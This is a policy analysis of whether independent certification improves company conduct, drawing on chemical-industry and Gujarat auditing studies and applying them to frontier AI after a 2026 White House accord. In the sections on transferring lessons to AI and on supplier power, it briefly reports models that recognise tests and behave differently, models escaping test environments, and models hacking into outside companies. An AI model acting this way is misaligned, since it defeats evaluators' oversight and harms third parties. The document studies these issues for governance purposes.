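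If only about seven associations out of thousands had an environmental code, then getting competitors to agree on common rules was much rarer than adding inspectors afterwards, though many associations had no particular need for a code. Nash found that codes appeared mainly in industries that the public distrusted, apart from the textile makers, who wanted to stand out from cheap imports. About a third of the textile association's members took part in its optional code, and they tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's that had codes of their own. In that industry, the customers' first-party codes helped to spread the association's second-party code.

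A better study would list every code that existed in a given year, including the obscure ones, and record whether each later gained outside checks, stayed the same or disappeared. It is too late to compile that list reliably for most industries, but one already exists for frontier AI. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, METR has recorded which of them had published a framework by December 2025, and many of the documents are public. In ten years somebody will be able to count how many of the twenty ended up with independent certification, without leaving out the companies that gave up.

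## Does independent certification change what companies do?

Independent certification can change what companies do, but there is little evidence that it usually does. After the American chemical industry's association required its members to get outside certification, researchers detected no resulting fall in the members' pollution or accidents. In Gujarat, India, outside auditors already inspected factories, but many of their readings were false. When the regulator and a team of economists changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

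### Selecting good companies and improving them

Certified companies may behave better than uncertified ones even if certification has changed nothing. Companies that already meet a standard can get certified most cheaply, so they have the most reason to apply. Resources' *Eco-Certification in Developing Countries* points out that programmes that mainly attract producers who are already green will do little for the environment. Even then, a certificate can help buyers find good suppliers.

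A weak scheme can attract poor performers, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe membership as a kind of insurance, since after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. They distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard, in which a company adopts the outward form of a standard but doesn't do the work it requires.

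Here, "adverse selection" means that poor performers join a scheme. But STAP's *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020), advice for a fund that pays for environmental projects, uses "adverse self-selection" for schemes that attract companies with good practices.

Both kinds of selection can mislead anyone who compares members with non-members at a single date. The table shows two invented timber schemes and the share of streams along which companies leave a strip of trees.

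| | Members before joining | Members after joining | Non-members throughout | How members look afterwards | What the scheme achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheme that attracts good companies** | 90% | 90% | 60% | 30 points better | Nothing |
| **Scheme that attracts poor companies** | 40% | 55% | 60% | 5 points worse | A gain of 15 points |

A researcher who saw only companies' results after they joined would conclude that the useless scheme worked and the useful one did not. Good studies therefore compare changes over time, or compare members with closely matched non-members.

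### Responsible Care before outside certification

Responsible Care, the chemical association's code, is unusually easy to study because American law requires both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions. In the scheme's first years, the association wrote the rules, members checked their own compliance, and the association expelled no member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. Companies that were dirty for their sector were more likely to be members in 1990, which fits adverse selection. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to belong. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so hiding poor environmental performance was probably not the only reason to join.

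Membership did not seem to help. In the company-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 than before, while members' rate was only about 2 points higher. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during the study, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if it had done no better than its rivals.

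King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the scheme did harm. When they used a stricter method that allows for lasting differences between companies, the members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. That method relies mostly on data from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers did, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

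Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tackled the selection problem more directly. They needed something that made a company more likely to join without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used facts about the company's other plants. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not directly make its plant in Louisiana any cleaner.

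Membership of the scheme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equalled three to four years of that decline.

The method fails if companies copy improvements from one plant to another, because pressure in New Jersey would then affect plants in Louisiana. The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and the measure. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations and no clear average effect in others. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution, as it was supposed to.

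Membership might make pollution worse by reducing the pressure on a company. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and that those inspections may have been more lenient. This suggests that membership gave companies some protection from regulatory scrutiny, though the paper did not show that lighter inspection caused the extra pollution.

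The main evidence in the scheme's favour is a fall in accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent, which implies a drop from roughly 4.3 to 1.3. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. By both estimates, the scheme reduced accidents before it required any outside certification.

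The same code may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while its neighbours breathe most of its legal emissions. If so, self-regulation works best where members mainly need to learn how to protect themselves.

### Responsible Care after outside certification

The association launched compulsory certification in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Researchers could then study a change of assessor in the same industry, under much the same code. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants and found that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect.

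*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for the likelihood and severity of accidents and also found no significant effect. If the earlier scheme had already prevented many accidents, the auditors may have had fewer left to prevent.

| | Plants and years | Outside certification compulsory? | Estimated effect |
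|---|---|---|---|
| **King and Lenox** | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | No | Members improved more slowly, but not significantly so in the stricter test |
| **Gamper-Rabindran and Finger** | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | No | 15.9% more pollution |
| **Finger and Gamper-Rabindran** | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | No | 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 by matching |
| **Vidovic and colleagues** | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | From 2005 | No discernible effect on emissions |
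| **Li and colleagues** | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | From 2005 | No significant effect on accidents |

The most likely explanation for the disappointing emissions result is that the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. According to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a company had to show auditors that it had a management system for setting environmental goals and assessing whether it met them.

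The lack of a discernible effect doesn't prove that certification achieved nothing. In one of the draft's calculations, members' emissions fell relative to other plants', though the statistical evidence was weak. When the calculation used proportional changes instead of pounds of pollution, the average effect disappeared, but there were signs of a reduction in 2009 and 2010. This may be because audits take several years to work, or because the deep recession around that time affected members' plants differently from other plants.

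The draft also left out plants that moved into or out of the scheme, so it could not show whether the prospect of an audit drove away the worst companies. Their departure would have made the Responsible Care badge more informative, even if it did not reduce pollution.

Andrew King later summarised the wider research in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). He wrote that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. Because these features tend to occur together, outside checks may be credited with improvements that the pressure produced.

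### Certification in other industries

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard on which the chemical association modelled its certification, has a better record. According to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies, one by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash and the other by Michael Toffel, found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study, by King and others, found no correlation between certification and emissions reductions.

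Potoski and Prakash suggest two ways the standard could improve compliance with the law. Some companies break environmental rules deliberately, and an outside audit makes that harder. Others don't know what the rules require, and a management system makes them find out. Either could work even though the standard sets no limit on pollution.

The difference from Responsible Care may arise because facilities generally chose ISO 14001, while chemical companies had to accept certification or leave their association. A manager who volunteers for an audit may already have decided to clean up. The better studies correct for this only imperfectly, because nobody records managers' intentions.

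In a 2008 meta-analysis, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined the results of earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. Participants performed worse than non-participants, according to the trade publication Environmental Protection (2008). Darnall and Sides asked whether certification matters, but this overall result doesn't show whether it does, because it combines different kinds of programme.

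*The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reviewed research on certified goods and services and found 37 relevant studies, only 14 of which used methods likely to give credible results. Six of the 14 found environmental or social benefits. The other eight did not necessarily find harm and may have missed small benefits, but this is a modest record for an idea that so many industries have adopted. STAP recommends that new certification projects choose indicators at the start that would show whether they are merely attracting participants that already perform well.

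Even a strict standard with a competent, independent auditor can disappoint, partly because a company's conduct also depends on institutions outside the auditor's control. In a 2010 field study of forest and labour certification in Indonesia, Tim Bartley argued that private standards can't bypass the politics of the country where companies apply them. For example, a certifier can ask whether a timber company respects local people's land rights, but can't settle who owns the land if the law is unclear. A factory auditor who checks for freedom of association faces a similar problem if workers have little real freedom to organise.

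### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

The best evidence about auditors themselves comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years, studying 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

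In 1996, a court had required such plants to have yearly outside audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

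Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. An honest auditor would have struggled to compete, since a plant could get a more favorable report elsewhere for less money.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which differed from the usual one in four ways:

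- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept them.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees in the first year, it covered the cost of doing the work.
- **Re-checking.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically within two weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
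- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, exceeded the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The colleges' re-checks put the figure at 59 per cent.

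Out of every 100 particulate readings, auditors passed 93, but the re-checks found only 41 within the limit. At least 52 of the 93 passes therefore conflicted with the re-checks, so a reported pass was more often wrong than right.

The auditors also reported suspiciously similar numbers. They put 73 per cent of particulate readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the re-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Readings just below the limit would have been convenient to invent, because they kept the plant out of trouble without looking too good to be true.

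Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their machinery more gently that day, while the re-checks were a surprise. But plants under the new system also knew their audit dates, and their auditors' reports were much closer to the re-checks.

The table combines all the air and water pollutants that the researchers compared. The figures are approximate and come from the study's statistical estimates.

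| Out of every 100 readings | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the limit, according to auditors** | 85 | 67 |
| **Within the limit, according to re-checks** | 56 | 62 |
| **Excess passes reported by auditors** | 29 | 5 |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

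Pollution also fell at plants under the new system. When Duflo and colleagues measured it again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants influenced the average, and when the researchers limited the effect of the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

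The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. Random assignment without re-checks would have stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor, but not from bribing the one they got.

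The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They warned that the effect might fade, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose their own scheme, because plants were assigned to the new scheme by lottery.

### What carries over to AI

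The finding about auditors' incentives should apply fairly well to AI, because it depends more on who can replace the auditor than on what the auditor measures. Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays the fee, as the factories in Gujarat did. The accord lacks even the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, such as a licence for auditors and a limit on how long they can serve one client.

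This doesn't mean that AI auditors will invent their results. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for routine work that almost nobody read, while the first auditors of frontier AI will get considerable public attention. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may protect their reputations better when there are few of them, but add that recent American history suggests this is not reliable without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

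The six companies could adopt most of the Gujarat reforms without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the checks. The assignments would need to last longer than in Gujarat, because a frontier AI developer's affairs are complicated and an auditor would first have to learn them. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year for complicated clients.

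The results from Responsible Care apply most directly to certification against management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier who checks that an AI company has a procedure for assessing risk does much the same job as the Responsible Care auditors, whose introduction had no discernible effect on chemical emissions. The evidence gives little reason to expect such a certificate by itself to make a company's models safer.

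The accord will also be hard to judge because companies choose whether to sign it. Those with strong safeguards might sign because they expect to do well, and those with weak ones because the accord has no pass mark. If the signatories look safer than other developers in 2028, that could reflect who signed rather than the accord's effect. The auditors could make later comparisons much more informative by recording each company's practices when they first arrive, before the company has time to improve them.

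The comparison with pollution fails on measurement. In Gujarat, the auditor and the re-checker could put the same equipment in the same chimney, and the law set the limit. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are much less mature. A model's score depends partly on the testers' skill at drawing out its abilities, so if a second team gets a higher score, the first team may have been less skilled without being dishonest.

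Some models can also detect signs that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. A factory's managers can turn down the boiler for an announced inspection, but an unannounced one will catch them. Unannounced tests are less useful when a model can recognise a test from its content, so two honest evaluators could get the same falsely reassuring result.

Re-checking should work better on the company's own conduct, because two competent auditors who read the same records should usually agree on whether the company ran a promised test on time.

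Researchers will also find it difficult to measure whether AI audits prevent harm. The Gujarat experiment divided hundreds of similar factories by lottery, while the accord has only six signatories. The study of chemical accidents covered almost 3,000 plants over 14 years, and a few percent of plants had accidents each year. Researchers can't wait for enough AI catastrophes to make a similar comparison, so they will have to study more common events, such as missed tests, successful jailbreaks and models that escape their test environments.

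Someone must also have the power to act on honest reports. Gujarat's worst polluters had reason to fear an accurate audit, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment. Under the accord, an accurate report would go to a committee of the company's own board.

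## What would push AI developers towards independent certification?

Governments and the developers' own accidents seem to have done the most so far to push developers towards certification. They probably explain why six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. However, no developer has yet let an outside body set the limit on how dangerous its models may be. Several forces that brought certification to timber, seafood and clothing are weaker in AI. No single customer is powerful enough to demand certification, and a developer would bear most of the cost of strict checks itself.

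### When private governance takes hold

Mayer and Gereffi propose six hypotheses about when private governance arises and works. They illustrate the hypotheses with examples but don't test them, so the list is more useful for spotting differences between industries than for predicting what AI companies will do.

They expect private governance to achieve more where large "lead firms" have economic power over smaller suppliers, as Home Depot had over timber companies. In *Gatekeeper power*, van der Ven reconstructs a more detailed case, farmed seafood, from archived web pages and interviews with ten people involved in standards. In 1999 an industry association, the Global Aquaculture Alliance, published a booklet of good practices for shrimp farms. Industry representatives had written nearly all of it. In 2003 the association decided that an independently verified label would be "too costly,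 complex and prone to liability". When it later started certifying farms, it used a body that had financial ties to it.

Then Walmart, which has about twice the grocery sales of its nearest American competitor, wanted certified seafood. Walmart's adviser, the NGO Conservation International, told the association to make its certification fully independent and give NGOs a proper role. The association agreed because it wanted access to Walmart's suppliers.

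No customer has the power over frontier AI developers that Walmart has over its suppliers. Developers sell to many people and businesses, few of which could hurt a developer much by leaving. Developers have more power over their own suppliers. According to Freedman and Hadfield, Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic could refuse to hire uncertified contractors. The companies best placed to demand certification from developers may be Nvidia, whose chips many developers need, or the large cloud companies. But Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft build models of their own.

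Mayer and Gereffi also expect private governance where companies have famous brands that campaigners can attack. They contrast Nike and Starbucks with Cargill, which has enormous power over its agricultural suppliers but almost no brand that consumers recognise. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are household names, so their developers seem to meet this condition. But a brand is most vulnerable when customers buy it more for its image than for a usefulness they can see. People mostly choose an AI model for what it can do, and they can try several in an afternoon. A model may also run inside another company's product without users ever learning who made it.

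In the clothing industry, lead firms had power over their suppliers and brands that bad publicity could damage. Nike could protect its name by imposing rules on its suppliers and leaving them much of the cost. OpenAI also has a famous brand, but it builds its own models. A strict standard would delay them, so OpenAI has less reason than Nike to adopt one voluntarily.

Private governance also depends on pressure from society, which builds more easily when campaign groups already exist and the issue is dramatic. Outrage at tuna fishermen killing dolphins led to a "dolphin safe" label, while less glamorous fish got far less protection. American students persuaded a group of universities to license only "sweatshop free" clothing. AI now has dramatic incidents and established campaign groups, but it lacks a demand that simple, and a requirement to "refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden cyber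 requests" would be harder to campaign for.

The fourth condition is commercial benefit, since companies adopt rules more readily if the rules save money or win customers. Walmart, for example, installed LED lights that cut its costs in the long run. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, because customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files. But preventing a stranger from using the same model to make a virus benefits everyone, so an individual customer has little reason to pay extra for it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity, which suggests that safety work can be expensive.

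The last two hypotheses concern governments. Mayer and Gereffi were writing about goods made in countries that often lacked the capacity to regulate factories and sold in countries that had no authority over those factories. They predicted that governments in China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies would regulate more as production concentrated there, and that this regulation would reinforce private schemes rather than replace them.

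The leading American AI developers never left the reach of capable governments, so frontier AI fits the starting point of Mayer and Gereffi's argument poorly. If public rules are missing, the reason is mainly political. The prediction that public rules would reinforce voluntary ones fits much better. California can now enforce a company's own safety framework, and the European Union gives companies that sign a voluntary code an easier way to show compliance. Mayer and Gereffi also noted that brands such as Nike had an incentive to support laws that would bind their less careful competitors, and Anthropic's support for California's law fits that pattern.

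### The threat of law

A company that expects a strict law may accept outside checks early to persuade legislators that the law is unnecessary or to influence what it requires. If several states are passing different laws, the company may also hope that a national scheme will replace them.

In mid-September 2026, a strict federal law looked possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic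 sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The threat soon receded. On 16 September, Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the November elections. On the morning of 29 September, the day of the White House accord, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the negotiations had stalled.

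The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board with enforceable technical standards. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, blocked the bill by objecting, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

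The six companies therefore promised to hire auditors when no federal law was imminent, though they may have been anticipating one later. Three days after the promise, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democrat-controlled Congress. A company that expects a tougher legislature next year has a reason to show good conduct now.

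State law provides a firmer incentive because it has already passed. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly audits from 2028, so hiring auditors now gives them practice. Nothing public shows that this was why they signed the voluntary accord. They may also hope for a single national rule. Cruz told the Senate that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". The accord can't override state law, but companies could cite it to argue that a light national rule would be enough.

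### Customers, insurers and investors

Business customers helped bring certification to the chemical industry when Ford and General Motors demanded it from their suppliers. Customer demand may also explain why several AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, since a certificate saves customers from sending their own inspectors. But there seems to be no well-documented case of a major customer refusing to buy a frontier model until an outsider had certified it against catastrophic risk.

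Business customers may push developers towards certified privacy and security long before they push them towards certified limits on dangerous abilities, partly because most customers don't suffer the harm those abilities cause. A bank wants to know that a chatbot won't leak account details. If somebody else uses the same model to attack a power station, the bank is no worse off than its competitors.

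Governments have better reasons to ask for certification, because they have to deal with the consequences of a catastrophe. They also want the products. On the day of the accord, the Trump administration launched an AI tool for government services. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), Trump said the tool could not "in theory, be hacked into" but provided no evidence. The purchase contracts may have required some, but mentioning such a requirement at the launch would have been an easy way to help make certification normal.

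Insurers could reward safety by charging certified developers lower premiums. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year to cover damage by its AI agents, and that certified developers cause half as many claims. The insurer could charge certified developers $6 million, so a $2 million certificate would pay for itself. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't do this yet because they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks.

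This creates a circular problem, since insurers need independent checks before they can reward companies for having them. Freedman and Hadfield advocate solving it with a law that licenses verifiers, but they give no example of an insurer that has changed a frontier developer's conduct. Even with good data, insurers may be reluctant to cover the worst cases, because one flawed model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires usually happen one at a time.

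The effect of investors is harder to judge, because a stock market listing can push a company towards certification or away from it. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks, and shareholders may want outside assurance about dangers that could destroy their investment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

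The same prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Investors who put up that much knew about the risks and apparently didn't insist on a certificate first. A warning in a prospectus also protects the company by making it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, thought financial pressure discouraged companies from regulating themselves. He asked whether anyone should trust companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to do so at the expense of their share price.

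### Accidents, public opinion and rivals

Published incidents have the clearest record of changing developers' behavior. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records and publish what it found. The accord, which covers unintended hacking, followed about two months later.

But the public mostly hears about incidents from the companies themselves, so developers get bad publicity partly for being honest. A developer that searches carefully for incidents and publishes everything it finds will look more dangerous than one that never looks. Outside auditors would reduce this problem if they could publish their findings.

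Public opinion favours more checking. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times cited, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. People can act on such views as customers or voters. But the poll doesn't show that they would pay more for a certified model, and there are hardly any certified models to choose from.

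Voters have had a more visible effect on data centres. Opposition to new ones had become a political problem for Republicans before the November elections. *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, according to Trump, executives had agreed to calm this opposition by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. People near a proposed data centre can organise easily because they are concerned with the same site, local council and electricity costs, but they tend to ask for things other than safety audits.

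When one company accepts stricter checks, its rivals can look evasive if they don't. The American forestry industry's certification scheme added auditors and an independent board while competing with the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its framework, but the published frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't include a similar promise. So far, there is little sign that one AI developer's stricter checks have led others to adopt them.

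Mayer and Gereffi describe how a common code saved money once enough clothing brands had codes, because a factory that supplied several brands no longer had to follow a different set of rules for each. This reason to converge may be weaker for AI developers, since each has only its own framework to satisfy. A developer would gain from a common standard mainly if states, customers or insurers each began to demand a separate audit.

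### Why did six companies sign the accord?

The accord's origin is fairly well documented, though mostly through anonymous sources. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and a state dinner for China's president the week before. According to the Semafor and Politico reports summarised in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and their conversation produced the idea. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent round a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump on 29 September. Huang helped to gather support.

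Semafor had one source for the story and two others who confirmed it, and Politico cited five people. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

These reports explain the timing better than the motives. The companies signed on 29 September largely because their executives were having lunch with the president that day. The six executives could each have had a different reason for signing, and the public evidence supports several.

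| Possible motive | What is documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Responding to accidents** | OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins; the accord covers unintended hacking | That the companies would not have signed without them |
| **Heading off a federal law** | The idea came from a talk with the Speaker, who then presented the principles without promising a bill | That the signatories wanted to prevent legislation |
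| **Reassuring voters** | Polls showed worry about AI, and elections were five weeks away | That the companies cared about the result, or expected an accord to affect it |
| **Pleasing the president** | OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2025 | That the other companies, or even OpenAI, signed for this reason |
| **Preparing for a listing** | Anthropic had drafted a prospectus, and OpenAI had postponed its plans | That investors had asked for outside auditors |

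The accidents are probably part of the explanation, since nothing else in the table accounts for the accord's wording on hacking. The companies may also have wanted to avoid a law, but they had little to fear from Congress that week. Johnson may have needed the accord more than they did, because he was facing calls for regulation and could now describe "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review" without proposing a bill.

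The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, called it only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the technology's risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg, who had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, also described the accord as a start. The text was vague enough for both men to accept, which helps to explain why it attracted six signatures and sets no limits.

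Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed, even though it was awkward to refuse in front of the president and their main competitors. This suggests that companies could resist both public embarrassment and presidential pressure.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the AI task force that the companies met in December, according to Stan. The companies had gone two months without announcing a common date for hiring auditors, and they agreed on one at that meeting. This is modest evidence that continued government attention can make a voluntary promise more precise, even without a law.

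### What holds developers back

The most obvious obstacle is competition to release quickly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two developers have equally good models and certification takes four weeks. Certifying a model prevents problems that would cost its developer $50 million on average. Releasing four weeks before a rival earns a developer $80 million, and releasing four weeks after one costs it $80 million. The table shows what the first developer gains.

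| | Rival certifies first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer certifies first** | $50 million | −$30 million |
| **Developer releases at once** | $80 million | $0 |

Releasing immediately is better for the developer whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip certification and gain nothing, when waiting would have left both $50 million better off. Companies in this position may sincerely want a rule but still not follow it alone. OpenAI has sometimes waited anyway. The day before the accord, it stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

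The two developers could agree to wait, but that would be legally risky because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and a safety motive is not an automatic defence. Agreeing on a test that any developer can take is much less risky than agreeing on a release date. Standards bodies can also be liable under antitrust law. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after people from one manufacturer used their committee positions to make a competitor's boiler part look unsafe.

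The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would run a similar risk if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote rules that smaller developers couldn't meet. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't exempt anyone from the law. It is unclear how much such worries have slowed AI developers.

Secrecy is a more practical difficulty, since each certifier with access to an unreleased model is another person a spy could steal secrets from. Auditors can work on the company's premises, as Illinois allows, but that slows the work and makes some auditors unwilling to do it.

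People disagree about whether there are enough auditors. The Frontier Model Forum found few organisations able to do this work. Freedman and Hadfield argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that there is no system to require and reward independent evaluation. The two views are compatible, because the right people may exist without yet working in organisations that could audit six of the world's largest developers by New Year.

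A bigger gap is that there is no agreed standard to certify against. On the day of the accord, Senator Thom Tillis suggested that the industry might begin with rules it could accept and "some sort of a certification", possibly similar to international standards for quality management. A standard of this kind is probably the easiest to achieve, because companies can agree on procedures without agreeing on how much danger is too much. But like ISO/IEC 42001, it would not limit what a model can do.

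Some developers will stay outside any scheme. Smaller companies may see certification as a burden designed by their larger competitors. Keeping the requirements secret makes such suspicions worse and prevents companies from preparing. In August 2026, large AI companies met officials at the White House and came away with a new voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about it.

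Developers in other countries are harder to include. The Paris declaration of November 2026, as published by Government.nl, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Yet Trump describes AI as a race with China that has no second place. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do even that, because the United States was ahead. American developers can use the same argument against any standard that binds only them.

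Mayer and Gereffi point to a partial remedy in which governments make access to their markets depend on private monitoring. A foreign developer that wanted to sell to American hospitals would then need the certificate too. This wouldn't stop people from downloading a model that its developer had made public, but most large customers prefer a supplier they can lawfully buy from and, if necessary, sue.

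### Does voluntary certification forestall law?

The main objection to voluntary schemes is that they make a weak promise look like a solution. Van der Ven lists the ability to "pre-empt more coercive forms of regulation" among the benefits of certification for large companies, but he takes the point from earlier research and doesn't test it. The cocoa industry's 2001 protocol is a better example, because it helped keep a labelling bill from reaching the Senate, and the companies then missed their deadlines.

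Some people treated the accord as a substitute for law as soon as it appeared. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

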